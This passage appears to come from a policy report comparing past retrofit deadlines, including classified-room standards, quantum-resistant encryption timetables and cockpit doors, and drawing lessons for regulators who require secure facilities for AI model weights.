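The official who granted the waiver could not be the one who accredited the room, and had to report the waiver to the national counterintelligence centre within 30 days. Other agencies no longer had to accept a room for their own work if it had a waiver, which made the room less useful to its owner. An AI regulator could copy this by barring a site with a waiver from receiving another developer's weights.

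Until 2022, an old room could keep its accreditation for a long time. That year's revision of ICS 705-02 added an expiry date to accreditations where applicable, according to Adamo Security's *What's different in ICS 705-02, released in early 2022*. Old rooms were still common enough afterward that the government wanted a deadline.

#### The 2028 deadline

A January 2025 memo from the Director of National Intelligence required all SCIFs to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028, according to *Modernizing the Secure Area* (Fisher, 2026). Isaac Fisher, who manages facility security at Honeywell Aerospace, writes that the memo shocked the defence industry. Private firms had to pay for the upgrades, and a compliant room costs several times as much as an ordinary office. Most companies spent much of 2025 deciding which rooms were worth keeping.

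The government was also revising the standard. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) expected that many existing SCIFs, perhaps most, would need a complete rebuild because the new version called for radio shielding in the walls, ceilings and doors. ODNI had warned in 2010 that shielding costs significantly more to add after construction.

Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* puts the average cost of a SCIF at $350 to $1,000 per square foot. At those prices, a 100,000-square-foot secure area would cost $35 million to $100 million. But most SCIFs are offices, laboratories or workshops, and a data hall with heavy racks and cooling pipes could well cost more.

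ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) records other complaints from contractors. At a meeting in March 2026, an industry representative said that a new government tool for assessing the risk from equipment signals was heading towards rating every case as "high risk", which would force companies to overspend on retrofits. He also said that accreditation was taking 12 to 18 months.

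On 4 May 2026, the counterintelligence centre withdrew the requirement for upgrade plans, which contractors had used to work towards 2028, according to Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026). The property firm says that individual programmes and agencies increasingly set their own dates, and that existing rooms will not be exempt from a forthcoming revision of the standard. It thinks contractors should keep building, but it earns money from such projects. Fisher's article, published two months later, still gives the end of 2028 as the deadline, so contractors may disagree about whether the date still applies.

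A contractor that rebuilt a room in 2025 may have to change it again under the revised standard, while one that waited may later get a shorter deadline. The Department of Energy's nuclear sites had a similar problem when their security standard changed during the upgrade. This is a reason to settle the technical requirements for AI data halls before setting a date for rebuilding them.

### Quantum-resistant encryption

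The National Security Agency (NSA) has set dates for replacing the encryption in US national security systems, which include classified and military systems. A powerful enough quantum computer could break the public-key methods that many systems use to exchange secret keys and sign software. The NSA (2024) says the replacement algorithms will be mandatory for both existing equipment and future designs. An earlier version of the guidance allowed waivers through an approved process.

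The table is based on FBK's *NIST, NCCoE, NSA*, a timeline from an Italian research institute.

| Date | What the timetable requires |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases must comply with the new standard |
| 31 December 2030 | Owners must have phased out equipment that can't support it |
| 31 December 2031 | Systems must use the new algorithms, apart from stated exceptions |

Under this timetable, buyers must stop buying non-compliant equipment four years before they must finish removing it. Equipment bought on the last day of 2026 can stay in use for four years even if it can never comply. That is close to the normal working life of an AI chip, so most owners could replace their chips on their usual schedule. The four-year gap would help much less with a building that should last 20 years.

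The timetable also separates being able to use the new encryption from actually using it, as a rule on confidential computing would have to.

The federal government has moved some of its deadlines earlier. An executive order requires the most important federal systems to adopt quantum-resistant methods for key exchange by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures by the end of 2031, according to *CNSA compliance to be mandatory starting in 2027*, by the testing company atsec. The previous deadlines ranged from 2030 to 2033, atsec says. We don't yet know whether agencies will meet the new ones.

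#### Stored weights and later decryption

These dates matter for weight stores because a thief can copy an encrypted file now and wait for a computer that can decrypt it. The file's own encryption would probably hold if its secret key is long enough. But if the system uses one of the older public-key methods to send or store that key, a thief who copies both the file and the protected key might later recover the weights.

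Suppose a developer meets the 2031 deadline by upgrading an old weight store at the end of that year, and its weights remain sensitive for three years. A thief who stole files just before the upgrade, still encrypted the old way, could decrypt them while they still matter if a suitable quantum computer exists before the end of 2034.

For most models this is a fairly small risk, because a thief's head start over people using open models is short. The risk is greater for weights that contain sensitive information from the training data. A developer could apply the new encryption to those files first, or delete the copies it no longer needs.

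### What went with success

The cases differ in the size of the retrofit, who paid for it, the penalty for missing the deadline, and whether the owner could keep operating without complying.

| Case | Size of the job | Who paid | Penalty | Could operation continue without compliance? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit doors | Small, one door per aircraft | Airlines | Loss of the right to fly passengers | No, with limited variances | FAA claimed full compliance on the date |
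| Reactor cyber security | Medium, across many digital systems | Plant owners | NRC enforcement | Yes, between stages | Common early date, full programme due in 2017 |
| Hospital buildings | Very large, often a rebuild | Hospitals, some with state grants | Building stops providing acute care | Yes, with an extension | Repeated extensions |
| Grid equipment | Depends on the equipment | Utilities | None with a valid exception | Yes | Exceptions continue in a new form |
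| Classified rooms | Large, often a rebuild | Contractors, for their own rooms | Loss of classified work | Yes, until re-accreditation | Required upgrade plans withdrawn |
| Quantum-resistant encryption | Large, across many products | Agencies and suppliers | Removal of the equipment | Until the deadline, then only with an exception | Not yet due |

Retrofit deadlines seem easier to meet when the work is small. Airlines could buy a cockpit door as a kit and fit it during maintenance, while many hospitals and contractors faced a rebuild. But modest requirements can fail too, as when most federal agencies missed M-25-03's one-year deadline. The agencies could keep using their data centres after missing it, whereas airlines could not keep flying passengers on planes with the old doors.

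Whether a regulator will impose a penalty matters more than how severe it is. Closing a hospital building is harsher than grounding an aircraft for a few weeks, yet the FAA refused extensions and California kept granting them. The FAA could be strict because few aircraft were likely to be late and other aircraft could carry their passengers. An AI regulator would be in a similar position if most covered models already ran at compliant sites, and closer to California's if most did not.

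Airlines, hospitals and contractors all had to cover most of the cost themselves, with very different results, so who paid explains little of the difference. Whether they could afford it probably mattered more. Leading AI developers are in a better position to pay than a rural hospital, but a small landlord renting out one data hall may not be.

Owners could sometimes make progress on an upgrade without stopping work. Reactors kept running during a programme that lasted almost nine years, and inspectors could check early milestones well before it ended. Without those milestones, an owner could have put off all the work until 2017 and then asked for more time.

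Six cases can't show how much each feature contributed. A retrofit deadline has come due in only three of them, and the cockpit doors are the only clear success. The doors were also cheap, backed by Congress and ordered just after a catastrophe, so any of these could explain the result. A regulator who copied the 15-month deadline without a recent attack might get much less cooperation. The cases also come from fields where equipment changes slowly, and none involved a thief who could steal everything of value over a network.

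The comparison still helps show which deadlines to doubt. Two-person approval and temporary limits on outgoing data resemble the cockpit door bars that airlines fitted in 2001, and a regulator could reasonably require them within months. A sealed and shielded hall is much more like a hospital wing or a SCIF, so there is little reason to trust a deadline for rebuilding one unless the developer already has somewhere else to put the weights.

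A retrofit deadline may fail even when the building has another use. A contractor can turn an old SCIF into an ordinary office, much as a developer can use an old hall for models the standard doesn't cover. But the government still needs the classified work done there, which makes the deadline hard to enforce. If governments come to depend on a model that runs in an old hall, they could find it just as hard to order the weights removed.
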